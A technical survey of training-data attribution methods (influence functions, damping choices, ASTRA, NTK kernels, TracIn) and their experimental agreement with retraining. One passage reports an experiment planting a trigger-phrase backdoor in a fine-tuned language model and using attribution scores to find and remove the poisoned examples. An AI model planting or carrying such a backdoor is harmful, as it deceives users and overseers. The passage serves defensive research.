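The number ξ measures how unequal the multipliers 1/(μⱼ + λ) are. It equals their weighted mean divided by their weighted root mean square. With very heavy damping, the multipliers are nearly equal and ξ is close to 1, the NTK end of the range. With light damping, a few flat directions can have much larger multipliers than the rest, which pulls ξ toward 0. When ξ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the multipliers is about 1.7 times their mean.

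The theory supports this rule only in part. The researchers prove that the LDS, computed with an ordinary correlation instead of the rank correlation, still rises with λ whenever another quantity exceeds ξ. Calculating that quantity would require retrained models, so they replace it with the fixed threshold of 0.5, which they chose because it worked. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, because ξ changes sharply in that range. They also prove, under further assumptions, that a little damping improves the LDS compared with almost none, so damping has a benefit beyond making the matrix invertible.

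They tested the rule in six settings, including logistic regression, ResNet-9 and a model that generates piano music. With both influence functions and TRAK, the chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently. All the tests used the LDS, so they don't show that the same λ gives the best top five examples for a person to read.

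### ASTRA and more accurate inverses

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two approaches to inversion in a method called ASTRA. It runs LiSSA's updates but multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse:

s ← s + α(P + λI)⁻¹[g(x) − (G + λI)s],

where P is the EK-FAC matrix. This makes progress in steep and flat directions about equally fast. For instance, suppose EK-FAC puts B's curvature at 0.5 instead of 0.25. With λ = 0 and α = 1, B's score starts at EK-FAC's answer of 2 and then rises to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, halving the error each time. Ordinary LiSSA needs many more updates because it has to use a step size small enough for A's direction.

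The researchers compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on two regression tasks, handwritten digits, clothing images with clean and partly random labels, CIFAR-10 and Wikipedia text. The training sets had only 896 to 6,144 examples. To measure the LDS, they retrained on 100 random halves of each dataset, with 10 to 100 runs per half, so a single task required up to 10,000 models.

ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. With one network, ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several networks often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaging over several networks gave 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. ResNet-9 has convolutional layers, for which EK-FAC makes extra assumptions.

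A better inverse helps when only the final checkpoint of one network is available. ASTRA's influence scores use no parameters from earlier in training, and the single-network version beat EK-FAC in most settings. The gain can be larger with several networks, as it was for the clothing images. With a single network, differences between training runs may limit accuracy so much that a better inverse helps little.

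Both methods used the same λ, so the comparison isolates the effect of the inverse. It doesn't show how well EK-FAC would do at its own best λ, which could differ because its curvatures are wrong. The researchers set λ to one divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of training steps, averaged over three stretches of training. This ties damping to how far training could have moved the parameters in a flat direction. The values ranged from 0.0009 to 0.10, with the largest for a network trained for only three epochs. Unlike the rule based on ξ, this choice requires knowing how the network was trained.

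The researchers also tested whether flat directions matter. On the digit and clothing images, they set λ to 0.0001 and kept only the part of s in directions above a chosen curvature. Dropping the flatter directions lowered the LDS substantially. This is a problem for methods that save memory by keeping only the directions of highest curvature, and it suggests that the rankings produced with a small λ contain real information.

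### The fragility argument

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, argued that influence functions are unreliable for deep networks no matter how carefully one inverts the Hessian. They began with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining was 0.97 with weight decay (an L2 penalty) and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

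The correlation was usually lower for larger networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, it was 0.87 for a small convolutional network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.69 for the small network LeNet and 0.36 for ResNet-50. The correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network on a tenth of MNIST.

These tests can make influence functions look worse than they are. In the comparison of architectures, each correlation covered only the 40 training images with the highest scores for one test image, and ranking images with similar scores is harder than separating those images from the rest. On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were also unreliable. Training the original model for two more epochs without removing any images changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could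 easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined both the experiments and the usual ways of validating influence scores.

Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining. They split the mismatch into five parts:

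- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the parameters near their current values.
- Networks rarely reach a minimum, so further training changes them even if no one removes an example.
- The formula is linear, while the true response to a removal is not.
- The solver only approximates the inverse.

In every neural network tested, the differences in starting point, damping and convergence contributed more than the linearization and solver errors. In logistic regression, all five contributions were small.

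What the formula does estimate is the solution to the modified training problem mentioned earlier, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). To remove z, start from the trained parameters θₛ and minimize

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n)L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first and last terms are the penalties on changed predictions and changed parameters, and the middle term raises the loss on z. For an image whose current logit is f₀, the penalty on its prediction is

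D = L(f) − L(f₀) − L′(f₀)(f − f₀),

the gap between the loss curve and its tangent at f₀. For a classifier, minimizing D is the same as training on the network's own probabilities instead of the labels. The trained network is therefore already at the minimum when nothing is removed, even if someone stopped its training early.

The Gauss-Newton matrix is the right one for this problem because the slope of D with respect to the logit is zero at f₀, so the part of the Hessian that contains the network's second derivatives vanishes. The Hessian is then exactly G + λI, and implicit differentiation gives the damped influence formula.

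The table shows the rank correlations between influence scores and three measured effects on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Agreement with the PBRF is good, though clearly weaker for LeNet. Each figure comes from only 20 deletions, with one retraining per deletion, so the low correlations with retraining may partly be noise.

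The PBRF can be used to check whether a solver works, but not to choose λ, because λ is part of its definition. In the three-image example, C ranks first with λ = 1 and A ranks first with λ = 10, and each ranking is correct for its own version of the PBRF. Researchers still use it as a reference. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates of group influence against the PBRF rather than against retraining on the reweighted data.

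The ASTRA results weaken the claim that influence functions can't predict retraining. An LDS of 0.5 means the predictions correlate moderately with the results of retraining from scratch, though the test changes half the data rather than deleting single examples. Influence functions may therefore predict the average effect of changing many examples fairly well, but their accuracy for a single example in a single network remains largely untested.

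### Correcting the size of a removal

The influence formula also assumes that the curvature stays the same when an example is removed. A *Newton step* takes the example's own curvature out of the Hessian before inverting it. For one training example z, this has the same effect as dividing the ordinary estimate by 1 − r, where

r = (1/n) ℓ″(z)K(z, z)

and K is the damped influence kernel. In the earlier model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, r is 1/4 for each example. The influence estimate for the last example was 3/4, and dividing it by 3/4 gives 1, the exact answer.

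Dividing every example's score by its own 1 − r gives *rescaled influence functions*. The factor doesn't depend on the test input, so it changes the example weight but not the kernel. It can still change the ranking. An example with a score of 1 and r = 0.9 rises to 10 and overtakes an example with a score of 3 and r = 0.5, which rises only to 6.

The correction matters most with light damping. The values of r add up to Σ hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ), which is roughly the number of directions with curvature well above λ. If a network has more parameters than training examples and λ is tiny, this sum can approach the number of examples, so most values of r are close to 1. The ordinary formula then greatly underestimates the effect of removing an example. With heavy damping, r is close to 0 and rescaling changes little. A Newton step is exact for least-squares regression but only approximate for a neural network,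 because it treats the loss as quadratic.

Rescaling each example separately doesn't account for overlap between examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of removed examples, based on the curvature of the quantity being explained. In six settings, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, this predicted the effects of removing groups substantially better than summing the individual influences did. The correction would help less when explaining a logit. In a linear model the logit has no curvature, so the extra term is zero. The method also still estimates the change in the parameters by adding up each example's separate effect, so it would miss the case where either of two identical images can replace the other.

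### When to pay for the inverse

Standard implementations of LiSSA start from the test gradient, so their initial scores are those of the final NTK with the target derivative. Further updates gradually turn the NTK into the influence kernel without changing the network or the weights. On the digit and clothing images, the LDS rose substantially as the solver made progress in flat directions. These results cover one test example per dataset, but TRAK's results without its inverse matrix also suggest that the inverse helps. The inverse is therefore worth computing when the goal is to predict how a model would respond to a different training set.

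Finding a group of harmful training images to delete is a weaker reason to use the influence kernel. In the image experiments by Tsai and colleagues, recording the weights during training improved deletion scores more than replacing the final NTK with the influence kernel did, and took far less computation.

ASTRA's share of the computation depends on the size of the training set. For the digit images, it used 200 updates with batches of 256 for each test image, or about eight passes over the 6,144 training images. The final NTK doesn't need these updates. With millions of training examples, the same 200 updates would cover a small fraction of one pass, and calculating the training gradients, which both kernels require, would take most of the time.

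A poorly approximated inverse Hessian can give worse results than no inverse at all. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* cites comparisons in which influence functions computed with LiSSA did worse than plain inner products of gradients, and the weak text results of Tsai and colleagues may be another case. The final NTK is the safer choice if there is no time to run the solver until the scores stop changing, or to check that the top-ranked examples stay the same over a reasonable range of λ.

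## Training the final model further without one example

Retraining a network from scratch on different data requires the training code. Many people who want an explanation don't have it, because they downloaded a finished model from a site such as Hugging Face. Wei and colleagues argue that these people can't measure what a training example contributed, since that would mean going back to before the network learned from it. They can only measure *sensitivity*, which is how much the model would change now if it trained a little more without the example.

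Contribution and sensitivity can differ a lot. Suppose the digit classifier learned an ordinary training image of a 5 early and now gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%. The image may have contributed a lot, but its loss derivative is now almost zero, so leaving it out of further training would change almost nothing. Contribution and sensitivity coincide for a model with a single minimum, such as logistic regression with an L2 penalty, because training it to convergence gives the same parameters wherever it starts.

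Sensitivity has one advantage over retraining, even for people who have the training code, because it describes the particular network that made the decision rather than what a training procedure tends to learn from an example.

### The reference test

Wei and colleagues measure sensitivity by training the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and comparing the two outputs. The full-data run is necessary because further training usually changes a network's outputs even when no example is removed. For example, suppose the loss on a test image is 0.50, and further training lowers it to 0.40 with all the data and to 0.43 without example z. Then z is helpful, with a sensitivity of 0.03, because the loss falls by that much more when z is included. Comparing the run without z only to the original network would wrongly suggest that removing z lowers the loss.

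The order of the batches also affects the result, so the researchers repeat each comparison with 100 random orders and average the differences. To leave out z, they keep it in its batch and subtract 1/n of its loss from the loss of every batch, where n is the number of training examples. Over a full pass through the data, this roughly cancels z's usual weight, and the result depends less on when z comes up.

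For their main results, they replaced the full-data run with the average of all the runs that left out one example. On two of the six datasets, subtracting the full-data run had left an offset that was the same for every training example but changed from epoch to epoch. Such an offset can't change a ranking, but it changes the cosine similarity they used to compare scores. After this replacement, a positive score means only that an example is more helpful than the average example tested.

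The test is far too slow for everyday use. For a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of movie reviews (the SST-2 dataset), the researchers left out each of 50 training examples in turn and trained the model further on the rest in 100 different orders. At about 12 minutes each, these 5,000 runs took around 1,000 hours of GPU time and covered only a tiny part of the training set.

### From one step to many

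The final NTK and the influence kernel correspond to different amounts of further training. To see this, raise the weight of example z in the average loss by a small amount ε and train for k steps with learning rate η. Near the final parameters, treat the average loss as quadratic. Along a direction with curvature h, let d be the gap between the parameters of this run and those of an ordinary run, and let s be the slope of z's loss. The slope of the average loss at the starting point affects both runs equally, so it cancels out of the gap. Each step changes the gap to

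(1 − ηh)d − ηεs.

The last term is a new push from z. The factor 1 − ηh shrinks the effect of earlier pushes, because the rest of the training data pulls the parameters back. Starting from a gap of zero, k steps give

d = −εs · η[1 + (1 − ηh) + … + (1 − ηh)^(k−1)] = −εs · (1 − (1 − ηh)^k)/h.

The slope s is ℓ′(z) times z's gradient component in this direction. Adding up the effects on the logit of x over all directions therefore gives the familiar weight −ℓ′(z) times a new kernel:

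Kₖ(x, z) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x)aⱼ(z) · (1 − (1 − ηhⱼ)^k)/hⱼ,

where aⱼ is again the gradient component along direction j. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive the same multiplier for a stretch of training in which the average gradients and curvature stay constant.

With one step, the multiplier is η in every direction, so the kernel is η times the NTK. As the number of steps k grows, (1 − ηh)^k shrinks toward zero wherever the curvature h is positive, provided the steps are small enough for training to be stable. The multiplier then approaches 1/h, which gives the influence kernel.

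The three images from the earlier example show the change. Their gradients lie along directions with curvatures of 4, 0.25 and 1, and here η is 0.1.

| Steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.89 | **1.30** |
| 30 | 0.75 | **2.13** | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.75 | **3.68** | 2.00 |
| No limit | 0.75 | **4.00** | 2.00 |

A ranks first for the first three steps, C from the fourth to the 24th, and B from the 25th on. A's direction is so steep that its score stops rising almost immediately, while B's score is still rising after 100 steps. As Bae and colleagues point out, stopping after k steps therefore has roughly the same effect as damping the Hessian by 1/(ηk).

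The formula also gives the right sign when the curvature is negative. When B's curvature was −0.25, the inverse Hessian gave B a score of −4, as if training on B would lower the test logit, when it actually raises it. With a hundred steps, the formula gives (1 − 1.025^100)/(−0.25), or about 43. The size of this score is less trustworthy, because it keeps growing with k and a real network's loss would stop being quadratic at some point.

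In a real network the gradients and curvature also change as training continues, so it isn't obvious that many steps still lead to the influence kernel. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result without assuming that the loss is convex. They follow the effect of slightly reweighting an example through a whole training run with gradually shrinking steps. If the run ends at a local minimum, the effect converges to the influence formula, except in directions with zero curvature. The proof assumes, among other things, that the example's gradient has no component in those directions at the minimum.

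The test used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the influence formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those obtained by differentiating through every training step. The part the formula misses had almost no effect on the predictions.

### How well the kernels match further training

Wei and colleagues compared eight attribution methods with their reference test. They used small networks on four tabular datasets, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and BERT on the movie reviews. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the other two, and measured the effect on the test loss. They did the further training at a tenth of the original learning rate.

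The plain inner product of loss gradients (the final NTK with the target derivative) was at first among the methods that agreed best with the reference, but its agreement fell with further training. The k-step formula predicts such a fall, because the multipliers start out equal and become increasingly unequal. Dividing by the gradients' lengths generally made the agreement worse.

Influence functions computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA were steadier, and their agreement sometimes rose with more training. On the census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, conjugate gradients eventually overtook the plain inner product. But neither version reached the inner product's peak.

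The influence kernel's formula implies that its agreement should keep improving as k grows, so this result is disappointing. Part of the reason may be the damping, which was 0.01 for both solvers. Under the rule that damping corresponds to 1/(ηk), this means ηk = 100. On CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.04 and about 98 batches per epoch, ηk was only about 4 after one epoch and 39 after all ten. The influence scores therefore described a longer period of training than the one tested. The researchers found that heavier damping improved the agreement, but they didn't fully tune the damping.

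Another possible reason is that the usual influence formula assumes the model is at a minimum. If it isn't, further training moves the parameters, which changes the gradient of z's loss. Wei and colleagues derive a formula that corrects for this. Near a minimum, the correction amounts to computing the gradient of z's loss at the parameters that further training on the full data would reach. They left the correction out of the main comparison to test existing methods as they are.

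A method can also use an inverse Hessian and still give scores much like the NTK's. *DataInf* inverts a simple matrix for each training example and averages the results, which avoids inverting one large matrix. Its scores usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from the plain inner product. They generally agreed slightly better with the reference than the inner product's scores did, but this agreement declined in the same way.

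Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and the movie reviews than on the tabular data. For the reviews, nearly all the reference scores were close to zero, with only one or two large ones at either end, so agreement depended on getting those few right. TRAK with a single network also did poorly, as it had in the retraining tests of Park and colleagues.

Some of the disagreement came from noise in the reference. Averaging over more random orders improved the agreement in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. In two regression tasks, the researchers also compared the methods with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found almost no agreement. They take this as a sign that gradient methods are better suited to measuring sensitivity than contribution. But the evidence is weak. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that noisy training should produce low correlations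 like these even for a method that predicts the average effect well.

The reference test detects wrong labels. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels among the examples they tested, trained for one more epoch, and measured how well the scores separated the flipped examples from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the result was 0.995 for the movie reviews, 0.76 for a credit dataset and 0.63 for the census data.

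The movie reviews also show that giving many inputs the same explanation, a complaint about representer points, isn't always a fault. For almost all 100 test reviews, the same two of the 50 training examples had the largest measured effects. One was the phrase "a fresh infusion", labeled positive. These effects were measured by actually training the network, so the repetition didn't come from a kernel. With only 50 candidates, though, the test could easily have missed training examples that mattered more for particular reviews.

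### Disagreement without error

When two kernels disagree in a deep network, it is hard to tell whether one is a bad approximation or they measure different things. Li and colleagues separated these explanations by using a model simple enough to compute every quantity accurately. They trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which has a single minimum, on 20,000 images of clothing in ten classes from the FashionMNIST dataset, and found that minimum to high precision. They then ranked 1,000 training images in several ways for each of 1,000 test images.

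They repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each pair of rankings, the table gives Kendall's τ and the share of images in the top 5% of both.

| Rankings compared | Clothing, τ | Clothing, top 5% | CIFAR-10, τ | CIFAR-10, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% | 0.970 | 99% |
| One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 38% | 0.058 | 28% |
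| Loss and margin | 0.747 | 93% | 0.944 | 95% |
| Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% | 0.501 | 69% |

The one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings were nearly uncorrelated, although both started from the same model and used the same training losses. For the clothing images, they agreed on whether an example was helpful or harmful only 52% of the time. The rankings differ because they describe different amounts of further training (with a damping of 0.01 for the inverse Hessian), not because either was miscalculated. A researcher who used one kernel to test the other would wrongly conclude that the tested kernel had failed.

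The two rankings disagree less at the top of the list, which is the part people read. They shared 38% of their top 50 clothing images, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Five steps gave nearly the same ranking as one because, at this learning rate, five steps were too few for differences in curvature to matter.

This suggests using the final NTK to predict how a little more training on an example would affect a finished model, and the influence kernel to predict a model that has fully adjusted to different data. That fits the earlier results, in which TRAK needed its inverse matrix to predict retrained networks.

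Even then, the kernel is only an approximation. Li and colleagues also compared approximate scores with exact ones for the same change, and the approximate scores became less accurate as the change grew, whether from a longer step or a larger increase in an example's weight. Scores for the logit did not become less accurate for a single step, because a linear model's logit changes in exact proportion to the change in its parameters.

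Removing an example can also produce a different ranking from raising its weight. For the clothing images, the two rankings nearly matched when the added weight was tiny (τ = 0.980), but less so when it was large (τ = 0.771). For the CIFAR-10 network, the agreement was close to zero at both weights tested, and the signs matched only 5% and 11% of the time.

Further training itself may explain why so few signs matched. Li and colleagues define influence as the change from the original network, whereas Wei and colleagues subtract the result of a full-data run. If further training raises an output regardless of what is done to z, both changes to z will seem to raise it. Reversing the sign for removals, so that positive always means supportive, then makes most of the signs disagree. A shared shift can't explain the low rank correlation, which may come from optimization runs that ended at slightly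 different points.

### Explaining the loss, the logit or the margin

The table also shows that the ranking depends on which output we explain. With two classes, the exact rankings for the loss and the logit are the same apart from their direction, but with more classes they can differ. Suppose the correct class is "5", the largest other logit is for "7", and one more training step on an image would raise the logit for "5" by 1 and the logit for "7" by 2. The image supports "5" if we look only at the logit for "5". But the step would lower the *margin*, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and may raise the loss.

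The right choice depends on what the user wants to know. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. In 500 of the training examples they changed the answer to a wrong one, and in another 500 they swapped in an explanation from a different question. They tested how well several gradient-based methods found each kind of error. They scored each method's ranking of the examples by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 here for a random one.

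Explaining the logit or margin of the answer worked well for finding the wrong answers, with average precisions between 0.64 and 0.94, while explaining the loss on the written explanation gave only 0.11 to 0.13. For finding the mismatched explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better. With it, the plain inner product of gradients reached an average precision of 0.596, compared with 0.242 with the margin of the answer.

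In another experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor that made the model give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. TracIn's average precision at finding the poisoned examples was 0.872 when it explained the answer's logit, but 0.481 when it explained the loss on the whole response. Removing the 500 examples that ranked highest by the logit and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 5%, as did removing all the poisoned examples.

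### Finding wrong labels

No single output works best for every method. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them with wrong labels, and ranked the images by their estimated harm to 5,000 others with trusted labels. The table gives the average precision of these rankings. A random ranking scores 0.198.

| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product of gradients | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
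| Influence functions (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |

TracIn was the best of the three methods when explaining the logit but looked like the worst when explaining the loss, which is all that many papers explain. Retraining without the 10% of images that TracIn ranked most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the logit and by 1.1 points with the loss. Influence functions raised it by up to 2.2 points and the inner product by up to 0.6, while removing random images lowered it by 1.7.

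The inner product and influence functions both use only the finished network, so comparing the first two rows shows what the inverse Hessian adds. It helped with all three outputs on ResNet-18 and also helped on ResNet-50, but made almost no difference on VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. The solver started from the plain gradient and ran for only 50 updates with a damping of 0.05, so on those last two networks its result may have stayed close to the NTK.

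As with representer points, success at this task doesn't show that a method explains single decisions well.

### Restoring the weights

Similarity between last-layer features found hardly any of the wrong labels, with an average precision of 0.216. Li and colleagues also report 0.197 for a baseline they call "NTK", but they computed it for the last layer only, so it isn't evidence against the full NTK.

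The low scores don't show that the features are useless, because plain similarity leaves out two factors that a gradient score includes. The first is the example weight, which comes from the derivative of the training loss with respect to the training example's outputs. The second is the test factor, the derivative of the explained output for the test input. In a separate set of runs, restoring only the example weight raised the average precision from 0.218 to 0.337, and the share of wrong labels among the 10% of images ranked most harmful rose from 22% to 43%. Restoring only the test factor changed almost nothing, and restoring both worked no better than the example weight alone.

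Both factors were necessary for the language model. For the wrong answers to science questions, plain similarity had an average precision of 0.100. At the best layer tested, restoring either factor alone lowered this to 0.052, but restoring both raised it to 0.984. For the mismatched explanations, restoring both raised average precision from 0.102 to 0.509.

The multi-class formula suggests why one factor wasn't enough. The example weight is a list of numbers showing which outputs the training example pushes up or down, and the test factor lists which outputs we want to explain. The sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products shows whether the example pushed the answer in question, which neither list can show alone. In the image experiment, the similarity score already contained part of this information, because it compared each training image with the average features of trusted images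 in its class.

Much of plain similarity's failure came from the missing weights, but the choice of layer also mattered. With both factors restored and normalized, three earlier layers of the language model each had an average precision of at least 0.979 for the wrong answers, while the last layer tested reached only 0.320.

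## When the kernel changes during training

The formulas for further training start from the finished network. To explain how a network arrived at a decision, we have to follow its training run, and the NTK of a finite network changes during training. An exact explanation therefore needs the kernel from every moment of the run. If we use the final NTK in place of all these kernels, we can write down the resulting error.

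### An exact sum over training

Suppose the training steps are so small that the parameters move continuously, which researchers call *gradient flow*. Let g_t(x) be the gradient of the logit at time t, K_t(x, z) = g_t(x)·g_t(z) the NTK at that time, and ℓ′ᵢ(t) the loss derivative of training example i. By the single-step formula derived earlier, the logit of x changes at the rate

Σ −ℓ′ᵢ(t)K_t(xᵢ, x).

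Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ −ℓ′ᵢ(t)K_t(xᵢ, x) dt.

Each integral is one training example's contribution to the logit. The formula holds for differentiable models of any width. The starting logit f₀(x) comes from the random initial parameters and is not attributed to any training example.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rewrote each contribution as a weight times a *path kernel*, the integral of K_t over training. The weight is an average of −ℓ′ᵢ(t) in which moments with a larger kernel value count for more. In the following example, training has two moments of equal length.

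| Training image | −ℓ′, early and late | Kernel, early and late | Contribution | Path kernel | Tracked weight × final kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 4 | 1.6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 0.8, 0.2 | 4, 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 1 |

Both images have a path kernel of 5, so their weights must be 0.32 and 0.68 to give the right contributions. If the same numbers described one training image and two test images, the training image's weight would change with the test image. Domingos notes that this differs from ordinary kernel machines, whose weights are fixed. The rewriting can also fail. If the kernel were 1 early and −1 late, the path kernel would be 0 but the contribution would be 0.6, which no weight could produce.

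Real training takes steps of finite size, and the gradient of the test logit changes during each one. Suppose the logit is θ² and a step moves θ from 1 to 0.5. The gradient at the start of the step is 2, which predicts a change of −1. The true change is −0.75, which is the average gradient along the step, 1.5, times −0.5. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) uses this average for the test input but keeps the training gradients from the start of the step, because those moved the parameters. The sum over steps then equals the exact change in the logit.

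The correction matters in practice. When Bell and colleagues rebuilt the predictions of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, using one gradient per step gave a poor match, although Domingos had expected ordinary learning rates to be small enough for the continuous formula. Averaging the test gradient over 200 points within each step gave a close match. They also had to save the network after every step, so the method is useful for checking the theory but impractical for explaining decisions.

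The weights are fixed if we treat the log-probability of the correct class as the network's output. The loss is minus this log-probability, so its derivative with respect to the output is −1 throughout training. The factor 1 − p is then part of the gradient of the log-probability, and so part of the kernel. The choice of output therefore partly determines how much of a contribution counts as weight and how much as similarity.

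### The error of the final kernel

Replacing K_t with the final NTK, K_T, turns example i's contribution into its tracked weight times K_T(xᵢ, x). The error is

∫₀ᵀ −ℓ′ᵢ(t) [K_T(xᵢ, x) − K_t(xᵢ, x)] dt.

The bracket is zero once the kernel stops changing, so only the loss derivatives from before that time contribute to the error. The error is at most the tracked weight that built up before then, times the largest gap between the early and final kernel values. In the table above, 80% of the weight comes from the early moment, when the kernel values differed greatly from the final ones. The final kernel therefore ranks A first, although B contributed more than twice as much.

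But loss derivatives are also largest early in training. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard training image of a 5, the first of five moments supplied 77% of the easy image's tracked weight and 44% of the hard image's. If the kernel stopped changing right after that moment, most of the easy image's score would still use a kernel value that didn't apply when the network learned from that image. The final NTK should therefore be more accurate for hard training images than for easy ones.

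We could correct for some changes in the kernel by adjusting the weights of the training images. For example, if every kernel value doubles during training, the final kernel overstates all early contributions by the same factor, which can change how an image learned early ranks against one learned late. But if training changes which images are similar, adjusting the weights can't correct for it, because each training image must have the same weight for every test image.

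### How fast the kernel settles

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (*Deep learning versus kernel learning*, 2020) tracked the NTK of ResNet20, a small image network, during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They computed a table of kernel values for a set of images at two points in training, then measured the distance between the tables as 1 minus their cosine similarity. This distance ignores changes in the kernel's overall scale.

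The NTK changed rapidly during the first two or three epochs, and within three or four epochs it outperformed the initial NTK by a factor of three. After that it kept changing at a roughly constant speed. This means there is no clear moment after which the error is zero, but it doesn't show how far the kernel finally moved, because successive changes may partly cancel.

They also tested the kernel from each stage by training the network normally up to that point, then switching to a linear approximation of the network, which keeps the kernel fixed. Switching after 15–45% of the training time was enough to match the performance of full training. This is encouraging for the final NTK, but kernels with nearly equal accuracy can give training examples very different scores, as the experiments with surrogate models showed. In the CIFAR-10 deletion tests of Tsai and colleagues, the final NTK did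 clearly better than the one from halfway through training.

In a more recent measurement, on a vision transformer, the kernel settled more completely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, computed the NTK for ten fixed training points during a run of 800 epochs. The gap between this kernel and a fixed reference kernel fell sharply within 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. Plots of the kernel values looked almost identical from epoch 219 to the end. By the paper's schedule, the learning rate at epoch 219 was still about 87% of its peak, so the kernel didn't settle merely because the steps had become tiny.

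Ten points give only 55 different kernel values, and a plot might not show small shifts that reorder training images. The run also pretrained a model to fill in hidden parts of its input rather than to classify. Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues don't compare the kernel's changes with the loss derivatives of the same examples. Epoch 50 is only 6% of the way through the run, but an easy example could have supplied most of its loss signal by then. To calculate the error of a final-kernel explanation, we would need both measurements from the same run.

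### Why fine-tuning may be easier

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has useful features, so it can skip the period in which the NTK changes fastest. The usual proof that the NTK stays constant assumes random starting parameters. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the result to pretrained starting parameters, including those of transformer language models, provided the network is wide enough. Shin and colleagues also discuss computing the kernel at the pretrained weights.

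If the kernel barely changes, the bracketed term in the error formula stays small throughout fine-tuning, and it doesn't matter when an example's loss derivatives were largest. We would need experiments to find out how wide the network must be, and how different the new task can be from the old one, for this to hold. If fine-tuning teaches the network to rely on new features, the timing would matter again.

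The exact sum also explains less of a fine-tuned model's decision, because the starting logit f₀(x) is the pretrained model's output, which may account for most of the final logit. A kernel computed at the end of fine-tuning can divide only the change from f₀(x) among the fine-tuning examples. Individual fine-tuning examples may also matter very little. In the *Traceprop* experiments on a language model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify movie reviews, the best attribution method reached an LDS of only about 0.07. *Traceprop* attributes this low score to the pretrained model mostly using features it already has and barely depending on any one fine-tuning example.

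### Adding up similarities or following an effect forward

TracIn directly approximates the exact sum. Its ideal form adds up the changes in the test input's loss over all the training steps that use a particular example. For a small step, the change is approximately minus the learning rate times the inner product of the loss gradients for the test input and the training example. The practical version computes these inner products only at saved checkpoints and uses each checkpoint to represent the steps around it.

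Such a sum leaves out how later training changes an example's effect. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, predicts θ for every input, and is trained with the loss ½(θ − y)². Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes one step on example P, with target 4, then one on example Q, with target 2. The step on P moves θ to 2. The step on Q changes nothing, because the prediction already equals Q's target. TracIn's sum, applied to the prediction, gives P a score of 2 and Q a score of 0, which add up to the final prediction.

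Without P, θ would still be 0 when training reached Q, and the step on Q would move it to 1. Removing P therefore lowers the prediction by 1, half of P's score of 2. The score correctly describes how the prediction came about but is a poor estimate of the effect of removing P.

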